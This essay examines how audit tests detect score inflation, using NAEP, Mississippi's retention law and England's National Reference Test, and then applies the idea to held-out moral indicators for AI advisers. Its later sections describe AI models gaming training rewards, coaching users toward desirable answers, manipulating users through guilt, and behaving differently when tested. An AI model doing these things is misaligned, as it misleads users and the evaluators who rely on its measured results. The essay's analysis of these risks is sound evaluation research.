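Two published comments on the proposal pointed to alternatives. Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010), in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, discussed computerized adaptive testing, in which software picks each question based on the student's answers so far. Students then see different questions, so a teacher can't prepare a class for one form. But the program needs a large and varied pool of questions. If the writers fill the pool with close variants of a few questions, coaching will work as well as before.

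Koretz and Béguin considered making the entire test unpredictable. They thought it impractical, since the state would have to develop a huge number of new questions and would have trouble linking one year's scale to the next. New York's eighth-grade results suggest that a state can make its test somewhat less predictable, though this may make trends noisier.

In the other comment, *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, Briggs (2010) called for experiments instead of audit items. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign schools to high or low stakes to find out how the stakes affect learning, which audit items can't show. But they would still need a measure of learning that coaching had not inflated, so the experiment would need its own audit measure.

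The options differ in what they cost, how much detail they provide and how quickly teachers get to know the questions.

| | Rotating forms | Audit items inside the test | A separate audit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | New questions every year, which many programs already pay for | Extra questions, testing time and analysis | A second testing program, unless one already exists |
| Detail | Can reveal memorized answers but not coaching on familiar types of question | Can compare groups of students or schools, if there are enough items | Depends on the sample; NAEP covers states and some large districts |
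| Exposure | Teachers see each new form and learn its habits | Teachers may learn the items once they have appeared in the test | Low if few schools take it and the questions stay secret |

Rotating questions is worthwhile in any case, because people are more likely to memorize a test that never changes. For checking a whole state's gains, a separate audit such as NAEP or England's National Reference Test has a much stronger record than audit items, which so far have worked mainly in one grade of one state. Audit items could eventually be more useful for locating score inflation, because they would reach every school and every tested grade. The state would have to use more of them than New York did and keep replacing them.

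Whoever runs the test would also have to want to know whether its scores are inflated. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in the current system, from teachers to state officials, benefits from larger score gains, and that in the short run audit items can only leave those gains as they are or make them look smaller. They conclude that self-monitoring tests will need either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the results.

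## How do audit tests lose their independence?

An audit test works only while the people who can change its scores have little to gain from raising them. NAEP's formal stakes are low, but governors and state education chiefs can still build reputations on its results. A policy can also spoil the comparison, even unintentionally, by changing which students take the audit test. Mississippi's recent reading gains raise both problems. England's National Reference Test is better protected, but in August 2026 the exams regulator used its results to adjust students' grades.

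### How NAEP scores became a political prize

Between 2013 and 2019, Mississippi's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose by 11 points. *Yes, Virginia, There Was a Mississippi Miracle* (von Hippel and Hogan, 2026) reports that this moved the country's poorest state from 49th place to 29th, and its average student from the 36th to the 47th percentile. Many people credited the state's Literacy-Based Promotion Act of 2013, which brought regular screening tests, teacher training in phonics and other reading skills, coaches for the weakest schools, and a reading test for third-graders. From spring 2015, students who failed that test had to repeat third grade unless they qualified for an exemption.

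The scores soon helped people's careers. Maryland hired Mississippi's former superintendent to run its schools, and a Florida nonprofit hired the state's former literacy director to promote similar laws elsewhere. By 2025, 41 states had adopted at least some of the nonprofit's reading policies. Some commentators treated the gains as proof that Republican states now run better schools. *Is U.S. Schooling in a Liberal Politics Education Crisis?* (Carnoy, 2026) disputes this, pointing out that only Mississippi and Louisiana have made significant gains in fourth-grade reading since 2013.

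Michigan made NAEP, the audit test, a target. In *Estimating the Overall Effects of Statewide Early Literacy Policies*, Walker, Nadal-Fernandez and Kilbride (2026) describe a 2016 reading law that aimed to make the state one of the ten most improved on the 2019 test and one of the ten best by 2025. Having that target doesn't show that any gains were false. They estimate that the law raised third-grade reading scores by 0.087 SD without increasing the number of students who repeated a grade.

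State officials stand to gain from a better NAEP result, and they control the promotion rules and the state test.

### What happens when weak readers repeat third grade

Critics of the Mississippi results focus on the promotion rule. Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, argue that most of the gain came from keeping weak readers out of fourth grade, where they would have taken NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve and a state removes the lowest-scoring share *p* of its students, the average of the rest rises by

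φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / (1 − *p*)

standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of students below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. Removing the lowest 5.6%, for example, raises the average by about 0.12 SD, or roughly four NAEP points.

Mississippi held back between 7.2% and 9.6% of third-graders in the three years that Wainer and colleagues list. They conclude that holding these students back would raise NAEP scores by at least 0.25 SD (about 9.2 points, according to Camilli (2026) in *NEPC Review*). But by Wainer and colleagues' formula, removing 9.6% of students raises scores by only about 0.19 SD, and a 0.25 SD increase requires removing about 13.5%. They mention that schools also hold students back in earlier grades, but they don't know how those rates combine.

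The larger problem is that students who repeat third grade usually reach fourth grade a year later and can then take NAEP. Noah Spencer, whose 2024 study credited the law with large gains, makes this argument in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms* (2026). The first students to face the new rule were in third grade in 2014–15. Those who failed repeated the grade in 2015–16 and were in fourth grade in time for the 2017 NAEP, although that test missed the students whom schools held back in 2016.

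The table applies this timing to the retention rates Robinson and Wainer published in *The Mississippi Miracle* (Skeptic, May 2026). It assumes students repeat the grade only once and stay in the state.

| NAEP year | Third-graders held back one year earlier, so missing from fourth grade | Third-graders held back two years earlier, so now in fourth grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| 2019 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
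| 2024 | 7.1% | 9.4% |

In all three years, the returning students outnumbered the missing ones. Suppose that 100 fourth-graders would have averaged 209 points in 2017 without any retention, and that the 5.6 missing students would have averaged 165. If the eight returning students average 177, after gaining 12 points from their extra year, the class average is 208.9, almost unchanged. If they gain 30 points instead, the average rises by 1.3 points. The state gets the full boost from removing weak students only in the first year of a retention rule, when nobody has yet returned. In Mississippi that year was 2016, when NAEP did not test fourth-graders.

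### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the boost to NAEP scores range from about nine points to about one, mainly because researchers make different assumptions about which students are missing.

| Assumption | Boost (NAEP points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest scorers disappear, at the state's full retention rate | At least 9.2 | Wainer and colleagues, converted by Camilli |
| The lowest 5.6% disappear | About 4 | Skeptic |
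| The lowest 2.4% disappear | 2.36 | Camilli |
| 2.4% disappear, most of them weak readers | 1.07 | Camilli |
| Held-back students return a year later | About 1 | Spencer's 2024 study, as reported by Camilli |

Camilli uses 2.4% to count only the additional students held back after the law, since only they can explain a change in scores. Mississippi was already holding back about 3.3% of third-graders before the law, and their absence had already affected the 2013 scores. He also assumes that the students held back are not exactly the lowest scorers, because some students who fail the test receive exemptions. In his simulation, the missing students would have averaged about 165 points, compared with 112 for the lowest 2.4%.

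Removing a share *p* of students raises the average by *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gap between the old average and the removed students' average. If the old average is 209 and about 2.4% of students are removed, the average rises by 0.0246 × 44, or about 1.1 points, when those students average 165. It rises by about 2.4 points when they average 112.

Camilli and Spencer both arrive at about one point, which is far more plausible than nine despite the limits of both estimates. They measured slightly different things. Camilli's simulation removes students and never brings them back, so it probably overstates the lasting effect of their absence. Spencer estimates that retention accounts for about 22% of the law's effect on the 2017 scores, but he warns that this calculation needs strong assumptions.

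In their May article, Robinson and Wainer lowered their estimate for 2017 to about four points. Because the state's average had risen by only one point since 2015, they suggested that the rest of the law might have lowered scores. But they still left out the returning students, although the retention rates in their article show that 8% of the previous year's third-graders had been due to repeat the grade.

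The January article by Wainer and colleagues had other problems. The Argument's *A lot of people are way too eager to declare Mississippi a myth* found that a draft ranked Mississippi 50th in both fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics, when it was 16th and 35th. Wainer and colleagues admitted the mistake and removed it before publication. Spencer compared Mississippi with a weighted average of other states whose scores had followed a similar path before the law, but the published version still describes this as a comparison with Mississippi students from earlier years.

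The Argument also points out that Mississippi's scores rose at every level of achievement. Between 2005 and 2024, the 10th percentile rose by 13 points, the median by 16 and the 90th percentile by 13. Removing the lowest 5.6% of students would raise the 10th percentile by about nine points but the 90th by only about one, so removing them can't explain the strongest readers' gains.

But much of that rise came before the law. Camilli compared Mississippi with Louisiana, a similar state that had no third-grade retention rule at the time. Between 2013 and 2019, Mississippi gained 10.6 points more than Louisiana at the 10th percentile, 5.3 at the median and only 0.9 at the 90th. Either missing students or a policy that improved weak readers' skills could produce that pattern.

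Timing helps separate the two explanations. Mississippi gained 11 points between 2013 and 2019, and about six of them came by 2015, before the new rule could have kept anyone out of fourth grade. Other causes must explain those six points, and the law may not be one of them, since the state's scores had been rising for years.

Robinson and Wainer note that eighth-grade reading scores have risen by only two points since 2005, compared with 15 in fourth grade. This is a reason to doubt that the early gains last, but it doesn't show that they were false. Spencer finds that the law's effects on state test scores lasted until at least seventh grade, though they faded somewhat.

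### A policy can distort an audit without anyone cheating

Wainer and colleagues call Mississippi's results a case of "gaming the system", which implies that officials intended to mislead. A retention rule can change which students take NAEP regardless of why it was adopted, so the absence of some students from the test is not evidence of that intent.

A state that was gaming NAEP might hold back more students just before a NAEP year and fewer at other times. The Argument looked for this pattern in recent data and found the opposite. Mississippi held back fewer third-graders in 2023, the year before their class was due to take NAEP, than in 2022, when the class had no NAEP test due the following year.

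Retention policies may also help students learn. *What happens when a child is told they might have to repeat third grade?* (Barnum, 2026) describes two studies, from Ohio and Indiana, in which students who narrowly failed a reading test went on to learn more, although most never repeated a grade. The policy may have prompted extra help or effort. But *Does State-Mandated Third-Grade Reading Retention Policy Improve Achievement?* (Mahmud, 2025) found that making retention mandatory had almost no effect when states already had similar reading programs. Mississippi's whole package had a larger effect, of 0.10 to 0.16 SD.

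An auditor has to allow for changes in who takes the test, even when a good policy causes them. The Learning Policy Institute's *Improving Student Achievement* reports that about 20 states now require schools to hold back weak readers in third grade, so it compares states mainly on eighth-grade scores. Reporting scores by age as well as grade would also help, because having older fourth-graders can raise a state's fourth-grade average. The Argument cites research showing that the average age of Mississippi's fourth-graders did not rise between 2000 and 2017.

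### Students who are in the sample but not in the scores

NAEP's sample can also lose weak students after selection, because schools may exclude some students with disabilities and some who are still learning English from the test. Until 1996, NAEP did not allow accommodations such as extra time, so schools often excluded students who couldn't take the test without them.

Accommodations let more of these students take the test, but they complicate comparisons over time. Testing students whom schools would once have excluded usually lowers a state's average, because many of them read poorly. But giving extra time to students who would have taken the test anyway may raise the average.

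In Mississippi, the share of fourth-graders whom NAEP counted as having disabilities rose from 9% in 2003 to 20% in 2024, according to Robinson and Wainer. The share who took the test with accommodations rose from 1% to 12%. If accommodations raised each accommodated student's score by a hypothetical ten points, that increase would add 1.1 points to the state's average. Spencer found no significant effect of the reading law on the share of test-takers with disabilities, so the law may not have caused the trend. NAEP could show how much these changes matter by publishing exclusion and accommodation rates next to each gain.

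### When the state test copies the audit

Mississippi also made its own test more like NAEP. Camilli quotes a press release in which NAEP's governing board said that state officials had consulted NAEP's published frameworks when they revised the state test in 2015. The frameworks describe NAEP's content and design but do not reveal its questions.

Copying a broad test can improve a narrow one, but it also makes the two tests less useful as checks on each other. Koretz and Béguin's weights show why. If aᵢ is the weight that the audit test gives to element *i*, the difference between the gains on the two tests is

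gap = Σ (λᵢ − aᵢ) Δπᵢ.

If the state test comes to use the same weights as the audit test, the gap between their gains is zero whatever teachers do. Suppose fractions and geometry each make up half of a domain, but both tests give fractions 60% of the weight. Students improve by 0.40 SD in fractions and not at all in geometry. If scores are simple weighted averages, both rise by 0.24 SD, while knowledge of the domain rises by 0.20 SD. The state's score is inflated by 0.04 SD, and the audit can't detect the inflation because its own score is inflated by the same amount.

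In this example the inflation is small because the audit test is nearly balanced. A state that copied NAEP might therefore have a better test and less inflation than before. But agreement between the two tests would then be weaker evidence that the state's gains were real.

Mississippi students also practiced a lot. A 2018 report on four of the state's districts, cited by Camilli, found that third-graders spent more than 11 hours on state tests in 2014–15. In the two low-performing districts, teachers stopped covering new content after the third quarter and began daily test preparation. Camilli thinks that testing and accountability may explain more of the NAEP gains than the reading coaches, because the coaches reached only a minority of schools. He also notes that mathematics scores rose, though the law's main reforms concerned reading. Some of this practice may have taught students useful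 skills, but we can't tell how much from the overall NAEP average.

### England's National Reference Test

England uses its audit test, the National Reference Test, to help set grades. Students take exams called GCSEs at about 16, and the exam boards write new papers every year. The reference test's questions hardly change, so it helps the exams regulator, Ofqual, tell whether better GCSE results reflect more knowledge or easier papers.

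According to Ofqual's *Background report*, outside staff visit a random sample of more than 300 schools each February or March. They bring the test booklets and take them away afterward. Each student takes one of eight booklets in either English or mathematics, and each question appears in two of the booklets. Schools, students and school inspectors don't receive the results.

The government first proposed a test that would track national standards without pressure from school accountability. After a consultation, it decided that the test's main purpose would be to help set GCSE grades. The first live test was in 2017, and *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) uses it as the baseline for every later year.

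| Share of students at or above the standard | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 7 | 19.9% | 22.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 70.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| English, grade 7 | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| English, grade 4 | 69.9% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

GCSE grades run from 1 to 9, with 9 the highest. In August 2026, Ofqual decided that the improvement at grade 7 in mathematics was real. According to its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), Ofqual told exam boards to take the results into account, so students needed fewer marks for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) describes the effect as a small increase in the number of students with higher grades.

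Ofqual did not lower English grades, although performance at grade 4 was significantly below the 2017 level. It said that the results did not show a clear and sustained decline. English results at grade 4 have been lower every year since 2017 than they were that year, but most of the fall had happened by 2019, and the 2026 figure is almost the same as the 2019 one.

The choice of baseline also matters for mathematics. Because the exam was new in 2017, Ofqual discounts some of the improvement since then to allow for the sawtooth pattern. Measured from 2019, the rise at grade 7 is 1.3 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The 2020 figure, 24.4%, was higher than the 2026 figure. The evidence for a real improvement since 2017 is strong, but how much of it came after teachers and students had got used to the new exam is less clear.

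### Are students still trying?

Students answer a short survey after the test. In both subjects, students in 2026 reported making less effort than those in 2017 and considered the test less important. Ofqual used the past relationship between students' survey answers and their scores to estimate how much lower motivation affected the results. It concluded that lower motivation might explain part of the decline in English but was not the main cause. In mathematics, lower motivation would normally reduce scores, so it can't explain the rise.

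That estimate relies on a survey, and students who say they don't care may also know less. The link between their answers and their scores therefore doesn't show how much better they would do if they tried. Experiments that pay students, like those done with NAEP questions, would give Ofqual a better estimate.

Attendance has also fallen, from 88% of the selected students in 2017 to 81% in English and 82% in mathematics in 2026. Most absences were for illness or other authorized reasons, but headteachers withdrew about 2% of the selected students. If only 10% of the extra absentees in mathematics would have reached grade 7, testing them would have lowered the 2026 figure by about one percentage point, a quarter of the rise since 2017. A similar pattern in English would mean that the real decline was larger than reported.

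Ofqual found no important change in the mix of schools, but that check can't show whether weaker students within each school were more likely to be absent. Ofqual would normally compare the selected students' primary school results, but it did not have those results for the 2026 group.

### Who gains from a higher score?

A school has almost nothing to gain from preparing its students for the National Reference Test. Each school supplies about one in 350 of the test-takers in each subject. If a school raised the share of its students who reached grade 7 by ten percentage points, the national figure would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, and every other school would share any benefit. The school would also have to prepare its students without seeing the questions.

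Students are in a similar position. Those who take the test in February or March sit their GCSEs a few months later, so a better national result could slightly improve their own grades. But with about 6,900 students taking the mathematics test, one student's effort makes no noticeable difference.

The incentive is greater for people who speak for the whole system. Ministers can take credit for rising attainment, and a group representing many schools would benefit if grades rose. They can't easily change students' answers, but they could press Ofqual to act on good results and ignore bad ones. Ofqual has some room for judgment, as its decisions on mathematics and English show. It says it aims to treat increases and decreases the same way, and it publishes its reasons, which makes favoritism easier to spot. There is no evidence that anyone put pressure on it in 2026.

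Using the National Reference Test to set GCSE grades also reduces its value as a check. If mathematics grades and test results now show similar improvement, that is partly because Ofqual used the test results to adjust the grades. The test covers the same curriculum as the GCSE with similar kinds of question, so it was never a full audit of teaching to the exam. It is better at showing whether exam papers or grades have become more generous since last year than at showing whether students can use what they know elsewhere.

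### What keeps an audit useful

The most important protection is to keep control of the test away from people who benefit from good results. A school's staff should not mark the audit or choose who takes it, and officials whose reputations depend on the results should not decide how to interpret them. NAEP does not fully meet this condition, because Phil Bryant, who was Mississippi's governor when the reading law passed, recently joined the board that sets NAEP's policies. One member can't change a state's score, but the appointment shows how hard it is to keep an audit independent of the people whose work it measures.

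An audit test's questions have to be maintained as well as kept secret. About a fifth of the students in England's sample take booklets in which half the questions are new, so the test's managers have replacements if a question leaks or stops working well. In 2026 they stopped using two English reading questions to compare years, for reasons that did not involve cheating. The marking standard for one had changed, and recent news events may have affected students' answers to the other.

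The students who take the test also have to stay comparable over time. Auditors need to report absences, exclusions and changes in age, and check whether students are trying as hard as before. Before seeing the scores, they should decide what evidence would justify using the results to change grades or policies.

The number of people who have seen an audit test's questions and how much now depends on the results are a better guide to whether the test is still sound than its age alone. A mathematics question that has been in England's test since 2017 has reached only about 16,000 students in ten years, and none of them had much reason to remember it. Mississippi gives its third-grade reading test to about twice that many students in a single spring, and failing it can mean repeating a year. Chicago had used the Iowa test for years when the stakes rose and scores jumped. A Michigan law made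 NAEP a target without anyone seeing a question.

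## What would a held-out moral indicator for an AI system measure?

Researchers who audited state tests could use NAEP because it already existed. Nothing comparable exists for the moral effects of AI, so a developer that wanted an audit would have to decide what to measure and then create an indicator for it. A moral indicator is any measurement that people use to judge whether something is morally good or getting better. It can describe the AI system itself, such as whether it gives sound advice or treats job applicants fairly, or the people the system affects, such as whether they become more honest or generous. In either case, the developer would reward the system for raising one measure, the target indicator, and keep another measure of the same thing, the held-out indicator, out of training.

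A system can score well without improving its users' judgment or behavior. An AI adviser might have excellent judgment and leave its users no wiser, or have poor judgment and still persuade them to give to charity.

Even when the indicator measures only the system, good answers are not enough. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (Nature, 2026) describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. Like the student who knows only the 3:4:5 triangle, such a model may fail on unfamiliar cases.

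Changes in users raise a different problem, because a lasting change may not be an improvement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with each participant for about five minutes. It was instructed to raise or lower the participant's rating of the act, depending on their initial rating, without announcing the direction.

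### An invented audit

Suppose a company tunes an AI that advises people on personal decisions to make users more concerned about outsiders. Its target indicator is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire published in *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016). Respondents sort 30 entities, including a close friend, a refugee, a murderer, a chicken and a coral reef, into four circles. The inner circle is for entities owed the highest moral concern. Each entity placed there scores 3 points, compared with 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so totals range from 0 to 90. In a sample of 117 Americans, the average was 44.2 and the standard deviation 12.3.

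The company randomly assigns new users to the tuned adviser or to an earlier version. After a month, users of the tuned adviser score 0.40 SD higher on the questionnaire. That is 4.9 points, about the same as moving five of the 30 entities one circle inward.

Real giving is the held-out indicator. The company samples users from both groups who have not seen the questionnaire, because answering it might make them feel they ought to be generous. It gives each user $10 to keep or donate to a charity that helps people abroad. Users of the tuned adviser donate 30 cents more on average. If the standard deviation of donations is $3, that is a gain of 0.10 SD.

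The share that carried over is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%, close to the 27% in Ho's comparison of 26 American states. But the other 75% can't be treated as inflation. State tests and NAEP both measure reading or mathematics, so most of a real gain on one should appear on the other. Attitudes and donations are much more loosely connected, even when nobody is trying to raise either.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, show how loose the connection is. Among ordinary American adults, a score one standard deviation higher on the scale went with only 0.14 SD more in reported donations, and the margin of error included zero. Crimston and colleagues found a stronger link in an experiment with 89 Australian students, who could join a letter-writing campaign for a chimpanzee's legal rights. Joining correlated with scores on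 the scale at 0.29. If these figures apply to the company's users, the expected gain in giving is

0.14 × 0.40 ≈ 0.06 SD, or 0.29 × 0.40 ≈ 0.12 SD.

Random error in people's answers weakens the correlations used to make these predictions. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of only 0.61 between the scores of people who took a ten-entity version twice, five weeks apart. Dividing by 0.61 to correct for this error raises the predictions to about 0.09 and 0.19 SD. The observed gain of 0.10 SD falls between them, so the users' concern for outsiders may have grown by as much as the questionnaire suggests.

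These predictions are rough. People who already care about outsiders may give more because of their upbringing or religion, and an AI that raises someone's score doesn't change either. The company would get a better baseline by measuring both outcomes after a program that nobody had tuned to the questionnaire, such as a course on global poverty.

It would also need many users. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about √(2/*n*) SD. For 800 people per group, that is 0.05 SD, so the true gain in giving could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.20 SD. Distinguishing a gain of 0.10 SD from one of 0.06 SD would take about 5,000 people per group.

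Apart from chance, the gap between the questionnaire and giving has several innocent explanations:

- Users may care more about outsiders but need the $10 themselves.
- They may care more about things the charity doesn't help. Twelve of the 30 entities are animals, plants or natural places.
- Wider concern may affect where people give more than how much. Among the effective altruists whom Law and colleagues studied, people committed to doing the most good they can, higher scores predicted choosing more effective charities but not how much they reported giving or volunteering.
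- Conversation may change attitudes and actions in different ways. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), prompting AI models to use information made them more persuasive on attitudes but not on behavior such as signing petitions.
- Giving may take longer to change than attitudes.

The less innocent explanation is that the adviser coached its users. An AI rewarded for raising questionnaire scores might learn to bring up dolphins and old-growth forests, which the questionnaire lists, or to praise users whenever they express concern for somebody new. Users would then learn which answers sound good. In Crimston and colleagues' 2018 study, scores were almost unrelated to a tendency to give socially desirable answers (a correlation of 0.09), but the participants had not spent a month talking to an AI tuned to raise their scores.

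The company could check for coaching by adding entities not on the published list, such as octopuses and people who will live in 200 years. These would work like the audit items in New York. If concern rose for dolphins but not for octopuses, coaching would be the likely cause. If concern rose for both but giving hardly changed, users might have wider sympathies that they don't act on, or they might have learned to sound concerned about everything.

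### Does the comparison with schools hold?

A gap between two measures is informative only under certain conditions, and the company's audit meets some of them better than NAEP does.

| Condition | State tests and NAEP | The questionnaire and giving |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the domain | Largely, since NAEP has a negotiated framework | No |
| The measures have different weaknesses | Partly, since both are tests | Mostly, since answers are free and donations are not |
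| The groups are comparable | Mostly, apart from absences, exclusions and retention | Yes, if the company assigns users at random and includes those who quit |
| Nobody gains from raising the audit measure | Formal stakes are low, but politicians care about the results | Only while the company keeps giving out of its training and decisions |

A company can randomly assign similar people to two versions of an adviser in the same month, which is an advantage over research on high-stakes testing. Nobody could randomly assign American states to such testing, so researchers had to compare trends and argue about what else had changed. The company would still have to follow up with users who quit. Suppose 10% of users leave the tuned adviser because they find it preachy, and they would have donated 0.5 SD less than those who stay. Leaving them out would raise measured average giving by 0.05 SD,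 half of the gain in the example.

Donations cost money, so they don't have the same weakness as questionnaire answers, but an AI can still raise them without widening anyone's concern. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) finds that language models write more effective donation appeals than people do, and notes that successful appeals often work through empathy, moral identity or guilt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's advantage over professional canvassers extended to real charitable giving. An AI adviser that made users feel guilty could raise both donations and questionnaire scores. Donations are still a useful check on the questionnaire, but they don't show what users value.

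A second questionnaire would be cheaper than a giving experiment but a much weaker check. Suppose users' concern for outsiders grows by 0.10 SD, and they also learn to phrase their answers in a way that adds 0.30 SD to their scores on any questionnaire about outsiders. Scores on both questionnaires would rise by 0.40 SD, so the carry-over would be 100% even though three quarters of the gain would come from phrasing.

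Tests of AI models can share errors in the same way. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks (standard tests) draw on a few sources: well-known ethical theories, a psychological theory of moral foundations, and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model's yes-or-no verdict partly reflects the answer words and their order, so two benchmarks with different dilemmas but the same format could be wrong in the same direction.

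The company can easily leave donations out of the training reward. It would also have to avoid using them to choose which version of the adviser to release. The adviser would have to behave as usual even if it recognized it was being tested.

### The missing agreement about what should rise

People argue about how much geometry a mathematics test should contain, but nobody wants students to get worse at geometry. Moral disagreements go deeper, because one person may see a change as progress while another sees it as a mistake.

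To score the full 90 points on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a person must put a child molester and a rose bush in the inner circle with their own family, which few moral theories recommend. Crimston and colleagues designed the scale to measure how people differ, so this is not a flaw for their purpose, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats a higher score as a better one.

Koretz and Béguin's weights make it possible to calculate the effect of such disagreements. Of the 30 entities on the scale, 18 are people and 12 are not, so people have 60% of the weight. Suppose users' concern rises by 0.20 SD for people and 0.70 SD for everything else. Treated as a simple weighted average, the score rises by

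0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.40 SD.

Someone who accepts the scale's weights would find no inflation. Someone who thinks only people matter morally would count half of the rise, 0.20 SD, as real and the other half as inflation. Someone who gives equal weight to people and the rest of nature would put the real gain at 0.45 SD and conclude that the scale understates it. All three could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether there is any inflation and how large it is.

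The same dispute affects the held-out indicator. Donations to a charity for people abroad are a suitable measure for someone who thinks distance is morally irrelevant. Someone who believes people owe more to their families and neighbors might see the extra 30 cents as neutral, or as a loss if the money would otherwise have gone to a relative.

Generous people also disagree. Law and colleagues compared effective altruists with people who had donated an organ to a stranger. Both groups had wider moral circles than ordinary adults. But the effective altruists showed less concern for friends and family than the organ donors did, and were 1.18 SD more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit many. A developer that rewarded users for resembling one group would move them away from the other on both points.

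Philosophy offers no settled standard to use instead. *Moral Progress* (Ruiz de Lira, 2024) describes moral progress as an idea that was central to the Enlightenment, later became controversial, and is now attracting new theories. *Whither Moral Progress?* argues that nobody can simply define moral progress as helping others more often, because it still makes sense to ask whether more helping is always better. This is also a reason not to treat any indicator of moral progress as moral progress itself.

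The same disagreement affects tests of AI models. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research group's overview of the field, finds that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same kinds of model. For example, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes in moral competence the ability to recognize when important information is missing, which a benchmark can't measure if it supplies all the relevant facts.

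A developer could avoid much of this by making a narrower claim. Instead of claiming that its users are becoming better people, which has no agreed domain, it could claim that they give more to strangers abroad and say they care more about them. That domain is fairly clear, and even people who don't consider the change an improvement could check whether it happened. An audit can test the narrower claim, but it can't establish that the change is good.

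### What existing tests offer

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to score moral progress. They trained two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using texts from that century, to stand in for the people of the time. They summarized each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to about 5,000 questions. In one task, an AI system learns about the values of successive centuries and scores higher the closer its own values are to those of later centuries. In another, the system also influences the simulated people, and its score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries.

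Qiu and colleagues call this approach value-neutral because it makes no assumption about the direction of progress. But a score that rewards closeness to later values assumes that later values are better. If people became crueler in some century, a system that anticipated the change would score well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the texts lack cultural diversity and that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. The data and models are public, so *ProgressGym* has no private part that could serve as an audit. Its users are also simulated.

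Most other tests examine the AI system itself. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some in which an AI advises a person and some in which it has to act. For each one, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another AI model checks which criteria a response meets. The paper describes a plan to publish 500 dilemmas and keep the other 500 as a private test.

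The private half is closer to a parallel form than to an audit like NAEP, because both halves share the same sources, pool of experts and scoring method. It could detect a model that had memorized the published dilemmas, but probably not one that had learned which considerations the experts like to see, just as the parallel form in Koretz's unnamed school district did not detect the effects of coaching.

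The criteria may be faulty. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be. Rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, as large as the difference between the best and worst of seven models they compared on a sample of 100 dilemmas. A low score may therefore reflect the criteria as much as the model. A developer that changed the criteria partway through an audit could also create or hide a gap.

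Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria, and the best model covered 89% of the experts' criteria. They take this as evidence that models know more about morality than their scores suggest. But a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81%, so this measure hardly separates strong models from weak ones. *MoReBench* also relies on reading a model's reasoning. *Notes on MoReBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this will reveal less about newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because more of their reasoning is hidden.

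The closest thing to a real audit of moral training is a study from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs, and received more reward for those it judged better. The researchers then gave it several tests that had not been used in training.

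| Held-out measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Cases in which the model sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choices of a fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgment did not improve on the other measures. It also began using "must" and "should" far more often, and the training rewarded those words more than any other feature of the writing that the researchers tracked. This looks a lot like coaching, although nobody intended it. The drop in the model's score on fables is weaker evidence, because choosing a fable's moral also takes reading comprehension, which the training may have harmed.

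If the researchers had held out only the consistency test, the training would have looked like a success. A model can be consistently wrong, so proposals such as the one in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* risk the same mistake. They would measure the structure of a model's judgments before anyone decides what the model should value. This would avoid disagreements about values, because consistency is easier to agree on than moral truth.

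A developer can also easily pick a held-out test that overlaps with the target. The ambiguous dilemmas in the Google study came from the published benchmark MoralChoice, and *ProgressGym* takes some of its questions from the same set. A developer that trained a model on *ProgressGym* and audited it with MoralChoice would be reusing questions, perhaps without knowing it.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) has stronger protections and a narrower subject, whether AI agents discriminate when they act. Its creators publish one set of cases for development and keep another private. Both sets contain a marker that helps reveal whether a model has trained on them, and an outside party can audit the private set without seeing it. The creators acknowledge that these measures protect against leaked answers but not every form of gaming, and that they work only for models the creators can rerun themselves.

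## Does it matter how the held-out indicator is used?

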